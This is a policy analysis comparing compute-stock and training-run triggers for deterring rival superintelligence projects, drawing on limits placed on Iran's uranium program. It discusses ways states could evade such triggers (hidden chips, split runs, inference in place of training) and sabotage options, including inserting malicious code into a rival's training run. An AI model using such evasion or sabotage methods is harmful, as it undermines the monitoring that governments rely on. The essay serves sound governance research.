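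For smaller models, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. By this measure, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much, so DeepSeek was not unusually efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) helps explain the pattern. It finds that improvements in algorithms may depend on scale, in which case they have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

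These findings answer a good part of Arnold's objection. MAIM is meant to stop a state from getting far ahead of everyone else, and that still seems to take a great deal of compute. DeepSeek showed that a follower can come close to existing models cheaply, which is less threatening. But Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, and their data ended in March 2025, so they could say little about the heavy use of reinforcement learning since then. They also relied on test scores, which don't measure how dangerous a model is.

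*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concludes from evidence of this kind that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". For deterrence, that scrutiny would mostly mean more spying, because a foreign government, unlike a regulator, can't test the model.

Computation after pretraining is a bigger problem for a trigger based on training-run size. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that later training alone drove 18 months of improvement. A trigger that counted only pretraining would have missed it. MIRI addresses this with a separate limit for later training, set at a tenth of its main limit.

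Inference is harder to cover, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold rule attaches any obligation to it. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference can often make up for 100 times less training. A developer who does this pays more for every answer and can run fewer copies of the model on the same chips.

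MAIM's red line is thousands of AIs doing research by themselves, which would consist largely of inference and small experiments. A state could begin such an intelligence recursion with a model it already had, without a training run large enough to cross a run trigger. It would need a lot of chips, though, and those would at least count toward a stock trigger.

### What a second trigger would catch

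| Way around the line | Trigger it weakens | Would the other trigger catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a run | Run | Often, because dividing a run takes extra chips |
| Building on an existing model | Run | Only if the state's chips exceed the stock limit |
| Disputing when a run ends | Run | Only if the state's chips exceed the stock limit |
| Using inference instead of training | Run | Often, because heavy inference needs many chips |
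| Renting chips abroad | Stock | Yes, if the run trigger covers the state's developers everywhere |
| Using chips outside the definition | Stock | Yes, if the run trigger counts FLOP on any chip |
| Buying early | Stock | Yes, once a large run starts |
| Hiding chips | Stock | Only if someone also discovers the run |
| Better algorithms | Both | No |

A "yes" in the table assumes that the rival can measure the second quantity well enough to act on it. A second trigger helps most in disputes over definitions, because wording that excludes an activity from one count doesn't usually exclude it from the other. It helps much less against secrecy, because a run on hidden chips at a hidden site is missing from both counts, and one informant might be the only person who could reveal the run or the chips.

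## What limits on Iran's uranium show about the two kinds of trigger

No government is known to have enforced a trigger against an AI program, but governments have been setting limits on Iran's nuclear program for well over a decade. Some applied to an act, enriching uranium beyond a set level, and others to a stock, the number of kilograms of enriched uranium Iran held. Iran says the program is peaceful.

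Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, which is called the enrichment level. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The stockpile is how many kilograms a country holds at each level, and centrifuge capacity determines how quickly it can enrich more. Most of the enrichment work is done before uranium reaches 20%. The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, explains that natural uranium has 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. At 20%, 28 of those 993 atoms remain, and at weapons grade, 1 does. A country with 20% uranium has therefore already removed 965 of the 992 atoms it has to remove. For uranium, breakout time means the time needed to enrich enough for one bomb, and building the bomb takes longer.

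### Netanyahu's line

In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. According to UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action*, he said, "The red line should be drawn right here," meaning before Iran finished enriching uranium to a medium level.

ACLJ's *Netanyahu Draws Red Line Iran Must Not be Allowed to Cross* quotes Netanyahu's reasons for drawing the red line at enrichment. He compared enriched uranium to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse. He argued that enrichment took years and needed large plants that outsiders could see, while Iran might build the detonator in a small workshop that nobody could find. Similar reasoning favours counting chips over looking for a training run.

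Netanyahu didn't name a quantity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu* reported that experts took him to mean enough 20% enriched uranium to produce one bomb quickly. When a television interviewer suggested 240 kg, he did not contest the figure, according to The Algemeiner's *Netanyahu Provides More Insight into His Red Line for Iran*. BICOM, a British research group that focuses on Israel, put the amount at 225 kg. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) thought 200 kg might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. But anyone could follow Iran's progress towards the line in the regular reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

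Iran stayed below the line by changing the material's chemical form. Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann report in *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* that Iran had made 324 kg of 20% uranium by that May, easily enough to cross it. But Iran had converted 142 kg into oxide for reactor fuel, which centrifuges can't enrich, and only 182 kg remained as gas. Three months later it had 185.8 kg of gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran*. That November, Iran agreed in an interim deal to stop enriching to 20% and to dilute or convert the rest of the gas.

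Israel never attacked over this line, so the threat may have worked, but the timing leaves some doubt. Arms Control Wonk (2012) noted that the stock had already shrunk slightly between May and August 2012, before the speech, because Iran was converting much of its new output into oxide. Iran also wanted relief from sanctions and had described the conversion as a way to build confidence.

Some Israelis thought the oxide was a trick. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said in April 2013 that Iran could convert it back to UF6 in less than a week, which implied that Iran had already crossed the line. He later put the time at one to two weeks. In Arms Control Wonk's *Reconverting Iran’s U3O8 to UF6* (2013), the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs estimated that Iran might convert about 100 kg back in roughly two weeks. But inspectors were watching the oxide, and Hibbs expected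 that any open attempt to reconvert it would cause an immediate crisis.

The oxide resembles a cluster that serves chatbot users, except that nobody inspects the cluster. Its owner could switch it to training in perhaps one to four weeks. A stock trigger that left out chips in civilian use would therefore be much weaker than Netanyahu's line, which is a good reason to count every chip.

### How the 2015 deal bought a year

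In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted three main limits on enrichment:

- a level of at most 3.67%, for 15 years
- a stock of at most 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, also for 15 years
- at most 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for 10 years

In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed around two thirds of its installed centrifuges. The IAEA checked that Iran kept to the limits.

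A rough calculation shows how these limits produced a breakout time of about a year. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which are to a bomb's worth of uranium roughly what FLOP are to a training run. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, with 25 kg of uranium-235 in it, takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium. The permitted stock already contained about 900 SWU of that work, and an IR-1 does around 0.9 SWU a year:

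(5,400 − 900) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

The table relaxes one limit at a time. It assumes ideal conditions and leaves out the time Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges.

| Iran's position | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| All three limits in force | About 12 months |
| 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium instead of 203 kg | About 3 months |
| 19,000 IR-1 centrifuges instead of 5,060 | About 3 months |
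| 203 kg of 20% uranium instead of 3.67% | Less than a month |

Each limit depended on the other two. If the only limit had been 20% enrichment, Iran could have built up a huge stock of uranium enriched to just below that level. A 203 kg limit on its own would have let Iran enrich that amount almost to weapons grade.

### From 3.67% to 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments exactly a year later and had dropped them all by February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Israel Hayom's *Iran's enriched uranium stockpiles 16 times higher than limit* (2021) reported that by June 2021 Iran had 16 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

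Iran also began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) cites an IAEA figure of 142.1 kg at that level in May 2024, at least three bombs' worth. By 13 June 2025 the IAEA's estimate was 440.9 kg, enough for ten bombs with further enrichment, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. So for at least a year before Israel bombed its enrichment plants, Iran had far more than the amount Netanyahu had called intolerable in 2012, and in a form much closer to weapons grade.

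An act line at 90% enrichment may have encouraged Iran to stop at 60%. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that by treating 90% enrichment as the sign of a bomb program, American officials implied they would probably tolerate anything lower. A run trigger has the same side effect, because a government that threatens to sabotage training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP suggests it will accept runs of 9 × 10²⁶.

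Warnings about Iran's uranium stock had a small effect. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, recounts that Western officials privately told Iran its growing stock of 60% uranium was a serious concern. In early 2024 Iran diluted some of it, reducing that stock for the first time. The amount was too small to change Iran's breakout time, and the stock soon grew again.

### The strikes and the lost count

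Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, and the strikes ended two days later. Brewer considers Iran's research on building a weapon a key factor in Israel's decision. American and Israeli intelligence had noticed signs of this research in about March 2024, including computer modelling and work with explosives and metals. He also mentions Iran's missile production, its weakened defences and President Trump's willingness to let Israel attack. Iran's large uranium stock made the research more alarming, but Israel probably didn't choose the date because of the stock's size.

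This is encouraging for a run trigger, because spies found hidden research that no satellite could measure. But Israel's intelligence on Iran was exceptionally good, and a government watching a Chinese or American AI project might not do as well.

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but did not destroy its 60% uranium, which, according to Brewer, lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The strikes also ended inspectors' count of that uranium. Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). No outside estimate of a country's AI chips is nearly that accurate. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the day the bombing began and had withdrawn all inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

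Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency and Western powers believed then that most of the 60% uranium was intact, but nobody outside Iran could go in and check. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By June the IAEA could not give the size, composition or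 whereabouts of the stock.

In June 2026, American officials said that a draft agreement required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stock, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's security chief insists that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also refuses to discuss inspections while Trump threatens further attacks, and that inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since the June 2025 war.

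A state that enforces a stock trigger by force may therefore lose the inspections it relied on to measure the stock. This would matter less for AI chips now, because no inspectors are counting them, but it would matter a great deal if two governments had already agreed to let each other count their chips.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, since in both cases a state acts before its rival has the dangerous capability. They wrote in September 2025, before it was clear how badly the strikes would damage the IAEA's knowledge of that program. They also argue that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to move underground easily. If so, bombing could destroy a stock of chips more thoroughly than it destroyed Iran's uranium.

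A September 2026 proposal for pausing AI development borrows from the 2015 Iran deal by basing its limits on how long a cheater would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. This is a sensible way to choose limits, but several differences between chips and uranium would make them harder to set and enforce.

A bomb uses up its uranium, so 440.9 kg is enough for only about ten bombs. Chips are more like centrifuges because they can be reused, so the 280,000 H100e that could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 103 days could then start another. A trained model is the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because it stores work already done, as Kimi K2.5 did for Cursor. In the calculation above, raising the uranium stock to 1,000 kg cut Iran's breakout time from a year to about three months without adding a centrifuge. A limit on chips alone would have the same weakness as a limit on centrifuges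 alone, because a state could begin its forbidden run from a powerful model it already had.

Uranium also has far fewer civilian uses than AI chips. Among the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that are not recognised nuclear powers, only Iran has produced and stockpiled 60% uranium, according to the IAEA, so its stock was suspicious in itself. A large stock of chips isn't suspicious in itself, since companies need one to serve their customers. Iran could also give up nearly all its enriched uranium without losing any electricity, because its reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel. A country that gave up 98% of its AI chips would have to shut down most of its AI services.

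Better AI models may help researchers build the next ones sooner, whereas having more enriched uranium doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster. A fixed number of chips would then give less warning each year. The 2015 deal faced a mild version of this problem because newer centrifuges enrich several times faster than the IR-1, and it restricted work on them. A better training method would probably be harder to monitor than centrifuges, which inspectors can count, because it may be a few pages of code.

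Finally, the 2015 deal applied to a country that had no bomb and agreed to reduce its uranium stock. China and the United States already have far more chips than would be allowed under a limit that made a 10²⁷ FLOP run take at least a year. Imposing that limit would therefore require compellence, which here means forcing them to give up chips they already have. Iran has kept its uranium through two bombing campaigns by much stronger enemies, and China and the United States would be much harder to force because both have nuclear weapons.

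## How each trigger affects the risk of escalation

A trigger that led to a mistaken or oversized attack by one nuclear power on another might be worse than no trigger. The size of the attack would depend a good deal on what the trigger measures.

### What each trigger puts under threat

A run trigger directs the threat at the few sites where one training run is taking place. The attacker can try to make that run fail and leave everything else alone, so the threat is mostly one of denial. Delaney lists the attacks that China might make on American AI, from mildest to most severe:

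- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- untraceable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics over a wide area

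Cyberattacks and cut cables could stop a single run, at least for a while, without killing anyone. But any attack on a run achieves less if the developer has saved copies of the partly trained model. For example, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 280,000 H100e for 103 days. If a missile destroyed the cluster on day 80 and the developer had a recent copy stored elsewhere, the remaining work would take 23 days on another cluster of the same size.

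Country B, the hypothetical country with all its chips in one cluster, would have nowhere to do that work. Country A, with a million H100e in clusters of up to 100,000, could lose one cluster and resume on another. To be sure of stopping A, an attacker would need to be ready to hit every large cluster A owned. Enforcing a run trigger against a state with plenty of spare chips could therefore mean attacking much of its compute stock.

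Delaney also describes sabotage that restoring saved copies of a model may not fix. China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work and not know which earlier copies to trust. Such sabotage does no physical damage, so it is probably less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But it is awkward to use as a threat, because an attacker who proves that it got in also helps the developer find the vulnerability.

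Under a stock trigger, an attacker would have to destroy far more. Even Colossus 2 holds only about 4% of the 35 million or more H100e that the United States probably has, so destroying it would barely reduce the total. Frontier developers don't use most of the other chips. Many serve cloud customers and recommendation systems, and Chinese companies rent some of them. An attack wide enough to bring the total below a limit would look like punishment of the whole economy, whatever the attacker said about its aims. Of the options on Delaney's list, only an electromagnetic pulse works on that scale. It would set AI development back by years but also wreck the power grid.

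In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique of MAIM that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller at RAND, an American research organisation. They object, among other things, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for a stock trigger but matters less for a run trigger, at least while the run is confined to one or two sites.

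A government could also respond to a growing stock by cutting off the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The United States can do part of this with export controls, without attacking anyone. China's most obvious option is to interfere with Taiwan's chip factories, which could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

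### Demanding that a rival give up chips

If the rival's compute stock is already above the threshold, the threat has to make the rival scrap chips or switch them off, which is compellence. Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined the word, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why this is harder than deterrence. A government that makes a deterrent threat can wait, because the other side has to make the first move. A compellent threat needs a deadline, since otherwise the target can promise to comply later. The government making the threat also has to say how much compliance is enough and convince the target that the pressure will then stop.

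Complying is also humiliating because everyone can see it. A government that scraps half its chips under threat can't claim it never had them, as it could with a secret plan it dropped.

The political scientist Todd Sechser argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that powerful states often fail at compellence because their power makes the target expect that giving in once will invite more demands, so it resists the first one. Demands for AI chips probably make this fear worse, because a country that hands over computing power has less of it for resisting the next demand.

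The target would lose less by switching chips off than by scrapping them, but their owner could switch them back on within weeks. The state making the demand would therefore want inspectors on site or the chips destroyed, and the target would have good reason to refuse both.

A threat against a training run also becomes compellence once the run has begun, but a developer can comply quietly by saving a copy of the model and pausing. Delaney suggests that the United States could attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns instead of admitting that it had yielded to China. The developer could also restart quietly, so the rival would have to keep watching.

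The difference in size between the American and Chinese stocks also complicates a common limit. China had perhaps 3 to 3.6 million H100e on its own soil in September 2026, roughly a tenth of the American stock.

| Common limit | What it would require of China | What it would require of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million H100e | Grow by no more than about 40–65% | Give up at least six chips in seven |
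| 50 million H100e | Very little, because its stock could grow about fifteenfold | Grow by less than half |

A limit low enough to restrain China would require compellence against the United States. Washington could instead apply the 5 million limit to China alone. That would count as deterrence, but it would require China to accept at most a seventh of America's computing power indefinitely. The argument for MAIM is that no great power will accept a rival's overwhelming lead. A common limit on run size avoids this problem, since both countries could obey it and keep all their chips.

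### Preemptive and preventive pressure

Strategists call an attack preemptive if leaders think the danger is imminent, and preventive if they want to stop a rival from growing stronger over time. A trigger based on training-run size creates pressure for a preemptive attack if the rival crosses it late.

Arnold, in his AI Frontiers article, describes the dilemma of a government that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence but isn't sure. It can wait for better information, or it can attack and accept the risk of retaliation. A simple model shows how little evidence might be enough. Attacking reduces the expected harm if:

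p × s × D > C

Here p is the probability that the run is dangerous, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, D is the harm from being dominated by the rival, and C is the harm from the conflict the attack would start. Suppose leaders think domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict. If the attack is certain to work, they should attack whenever p is above 10%. If it has an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%.

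The model leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting is usually better while there is time, because new evidence may show that no attack is needed. During a 15-week run, leaders could wait for several weeks, but in the last few days they would have to decide on whatever evidence they had.

The RAND critics think the developer would hurry too. Mazarr explains that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the threat may encourage it to finish sooner instead of stopping. Arnold worries about a spiral in which each government wants to attack first because it expects an attack on its own project.

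Leaders might not get clear evidence that a rival has built superintelligence, even after it happens. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman recalls that the US government learned of the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive particles that British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters over the following days and weeks. Some senior officials still didn't believe it. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A trigger based on the size of a single training run is even harder to apply, because leaders need the evidence before the run ends.

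*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was. Participants who believed that AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Someone is most likely to point out that a training run may be harmless during those procedures.

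An early stock trigger leaves time for such procedures, but it could justify an attack on a rival that has done nothing except add computing power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AI race. He lists data centres, chip factories, power stations and researchers among the possible targets. Most of these help build or run a stock of chips, so a stock trigger could make nearly all of them seem relevant.

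Rapid growth in a rival's compute stock makes an early attack more tempting, because a government that expects to fight over the stock eventually will face more targets and a stronger rival each year it waits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in a board game about the AI race, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action. This is weak evidence about real leaders, since the players risk nothing, but the game's designers described the behaviour in 2024, before anyone had proposed MAIM.

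The strength of these pressures depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because a state could not test a disarming first strike in advance and its rival could hide its missiles or use decoys. CNAS also thinks that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If they are right, D is smaller and leaders need much better evidence before attacking. If domination were only twice as bad as the conflict, an attack with an even chance of success would never be worthwhile. However, Mueller cautions that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

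### Two false alarms

In Arnold's example, China buys a stockpile of chips for a cloud service, Washington responds with sabotage, and China may then retaliate. Washington could count the chips accurately but misjudge their purpose. Ordinary commercial growth in data centres could lead to the same mistake every year unless the limit rose with it.

A run trigger can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose a Chinese company uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that only generates video. The run exceeds a trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP, and from outside it looks much like an attempt to build superintelligence. Another company might use as much compute to train a chatbot that turns out worse than its competitors.

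The United States would have months to recognise the cloud service, for example by watching whether China rented out the chips. It could never be entirely reassured, because China could use them for training later. With the video model, information about the training data from an insider or an intercepted message could prevent an attack, but only if it arrived before the run ended. Once the company released the model, there would be little doubt about what the run had been for.

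Even a good intelligence agency will raise many false alarms if dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a country starts twenty runs above the trigger in a year, and one of them is a bid for superintelligence. An agency that judges each run correctly nine times in ten would raise, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so each alarm would have a 32% chance of being correct. In the model above, leaders whose attack had an even chance of working would attack if they saw more than a 20% chance that a run was a bid for superintelligence, so they would act on this alarm even though it was probably false.

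Checking for violations can cause a crisis. Arnold points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets. This is a bigger problem for a trigger based on training-run size, because it relies on sources inside the developer who could also copy the model. A trigger based on national compute stock can be checked with the help of customs records and satellite images, which contain little worth stealing.

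### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of MAIM is that a rival can deter the sabotage too. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States might also think they were bluffing, since Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

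Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to argue that red lines can be vague. They say nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke American retaliation, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. But if that threat works, it should also discourage China from attacking the power supply of American data centres.

A cyberattack that corrupts one training run is probably too limited to provoke nuclear retaliation, and Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal. A threat tied to a single run is therefore more credible than one tied to a country's total compute stock, but it is also less likely to stop a determined developer.

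Delaney puts rough numbers on the dispute. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. By the same figures, the chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down is:

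0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17%

These are one analyst's guesses, and they do not depend on which trigger China uses. But a demand to scrap chips is harder to accept than a demand to pause a run. If demanding that chips be scrapped halved the chance that the United States would back down, that chance would fall from 25% to about 13%, and the 17% would rise to about 29%.

### Does the danger come from the race itself?

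The RAND critics' most serious charge is that MAIM would be deeply destabilising. Each side would study the other's AI program with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes from their critique.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They regard pursuing total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. In their view, MAIM makes the race safer because it adds escalation ladders, discussions of red lines, and inspections where states would otherwise attack without warning.

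*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support for this reply. Root models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then gets one more point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 instead of 3.

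Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of the basic game. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition even less stable. The prospects improve when the model includes dangers both countries face, such as losing control of an AI, because these could give them a reason to cooperate.

Whatever the trigger, a government that announces a red line is in effect promising to leave its rival alone below that line. In the model's basic game, nobody would believe the promise, because the government would gain from sabotage even if its rival stayed below the line. The rival would then have little reason to do so.

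Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the fear would exist without an announced trigger, but the choice of trigger still affects how a crisis would unfold. The gradual escalation they recommend requires a target small enough for mild sabotage to matter and enough time for several steps. A national compute stock is too large a target, and a training-run trigger that comes late leaves too little time. A public threshold may also make it harder for leaders to hold back, since a president who did nothing after it was crossed could look weak even if the run was probably harmless.

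### Restraint instead of sabotage

Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment at which an attack makes sense. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, gather better intelligence on the other, harden, hide and disperse its data centres, and keep the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

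Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little. His plan also depends on gradual progress. If thousands of AIs doing research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a government might regret having promised not to interfere.

Making AI projects more resilient to attack would also make both triggers harder to use, because chips dispersed among hidden sites are harder to count and a training run there is harder to find. A government that still relied on a trigger might see the dispersal as preparation for a secret project. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, while Mazarr wants extensive protection so that nobody thinks an attack would succeed.

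In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds a third possibility, rewarding restraint. Agreements to share technology or allow outside scrutiny of projects could make leaving a rival alone more attractive than attacking it. They might also make it easier to tell a cloud service or a video model from a bid for dominance.

When Mazarr wrote, neither government seemed to believe it was approaching strategic defeat. He thought this could change if a single, decisive threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. A government that announces a trigger might persuade its rival and its own public that it has found such a threshold.

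## Choosing a trigger, or combining the two

A government that decides to threaten sabotage can tie the threat to the size of a single training run, a country's total stock of chips, both, or an estimate of breakout time. It can also keep its threshold secret. Each option suits a particular situation.

A run trigger alone makes the most sense when the government has good sources inside the rival's AI projects and the rival already owns too many chips for a stock limit to be realistic. The threat then covers only a few sites, so it is easier to believe. The trigger fails if a run can finish before the government finds out about it and responds.

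A stock trigger alone works best against a rival country that still has few chips. It gives the deterring government early warning without requiring a spy in the rival's laboratory. It fails once the rival is over the limit, because the government then has to make the rival give up chips.

A government could also use both triggers and attach a different response to each. Growth in a rival's compute stock gives early warning, and a large training run shows what the rival is using the chips for. This approach fails if leaders under pressure treat chip counts as grounds for an attack, or if the rival hides both the chips and the run.

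With a breakout trigger, the government would act when it thought the rival could finish a forbidden run within, for example, six months. This estimate takes account of the rival's chips, networks and existing models together. But the rival can't see the estimate, so it may not know that it is about to trigger a response.

Finally, the government can choose not to publish a threshold. The rival then can't build up to just below a known limit, and leaders can ignore a run that looks harmless. This option fails if the rival badly misjudges what the government will tolerate, or if the government never decides this itself and keeps finding reasons to wait.

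Three detailed treaty designs show how limits on training runs and chips can work together. Because they are written for a treaty, only parts of them would help a government that is relying solely on its own threats.

### A low limit on runs, with monitors watching the chips

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get it approved, and monitors could pause it. Smaller runs would not need approval. People could keep using existing models of any size, but the treaty would restrict research into better algorithms.

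A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute. MIRI doesn't consider current models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and because algorithms will improve before any treaty comes into force. It would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can measure those until after training, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP beforehand.

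Under the draft, members would enforce the limit on training runs by finding existing chips, moving them into monitored facilities and tracking new ones. The draft doesn't cap the number of chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster an owner could have without registering it, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at about half of peak speed. MIRI concedes that monitors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

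These numbers would not work for a threat without a treaty. Commercial developers routinely exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster of 280,000 H100e would pass in two and a half hours, so the threat would amount to a demand that a whole industry stop. MIRI notes that a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 1,000 chips. A government acting alone would have to set its threshold far higher and accept that some dangerous work might fall below it.

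### Accounting for 98.5% of the chips

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, which would let AI development continue under joint American and Chinese supervision. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text. They would also locate existing chips, mostly from sales records and because large data centres are hard to hide, and move them to licensed sites that the other side could audit. The plan's team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models at these sites, under a limit on the models' abilities that both countries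 would raise together.

If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the other 1.5% would be 750,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 39 days. But Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a secret project with this share of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That calculation assumes that progress depends mainly on compute. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has around 200 million. Plan A expands the legal stock and slows research on algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a chip. If someone found a method that needed far less compute, the time could be much shorter than a decade. The larger legal stock would also be dangerous if the agreement collapsed, since both countries could quickly redirect it to a race.

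One participant in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan prefers a variant called Plan A*, which would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. This variant is closer to a stock trigger, and the participant thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

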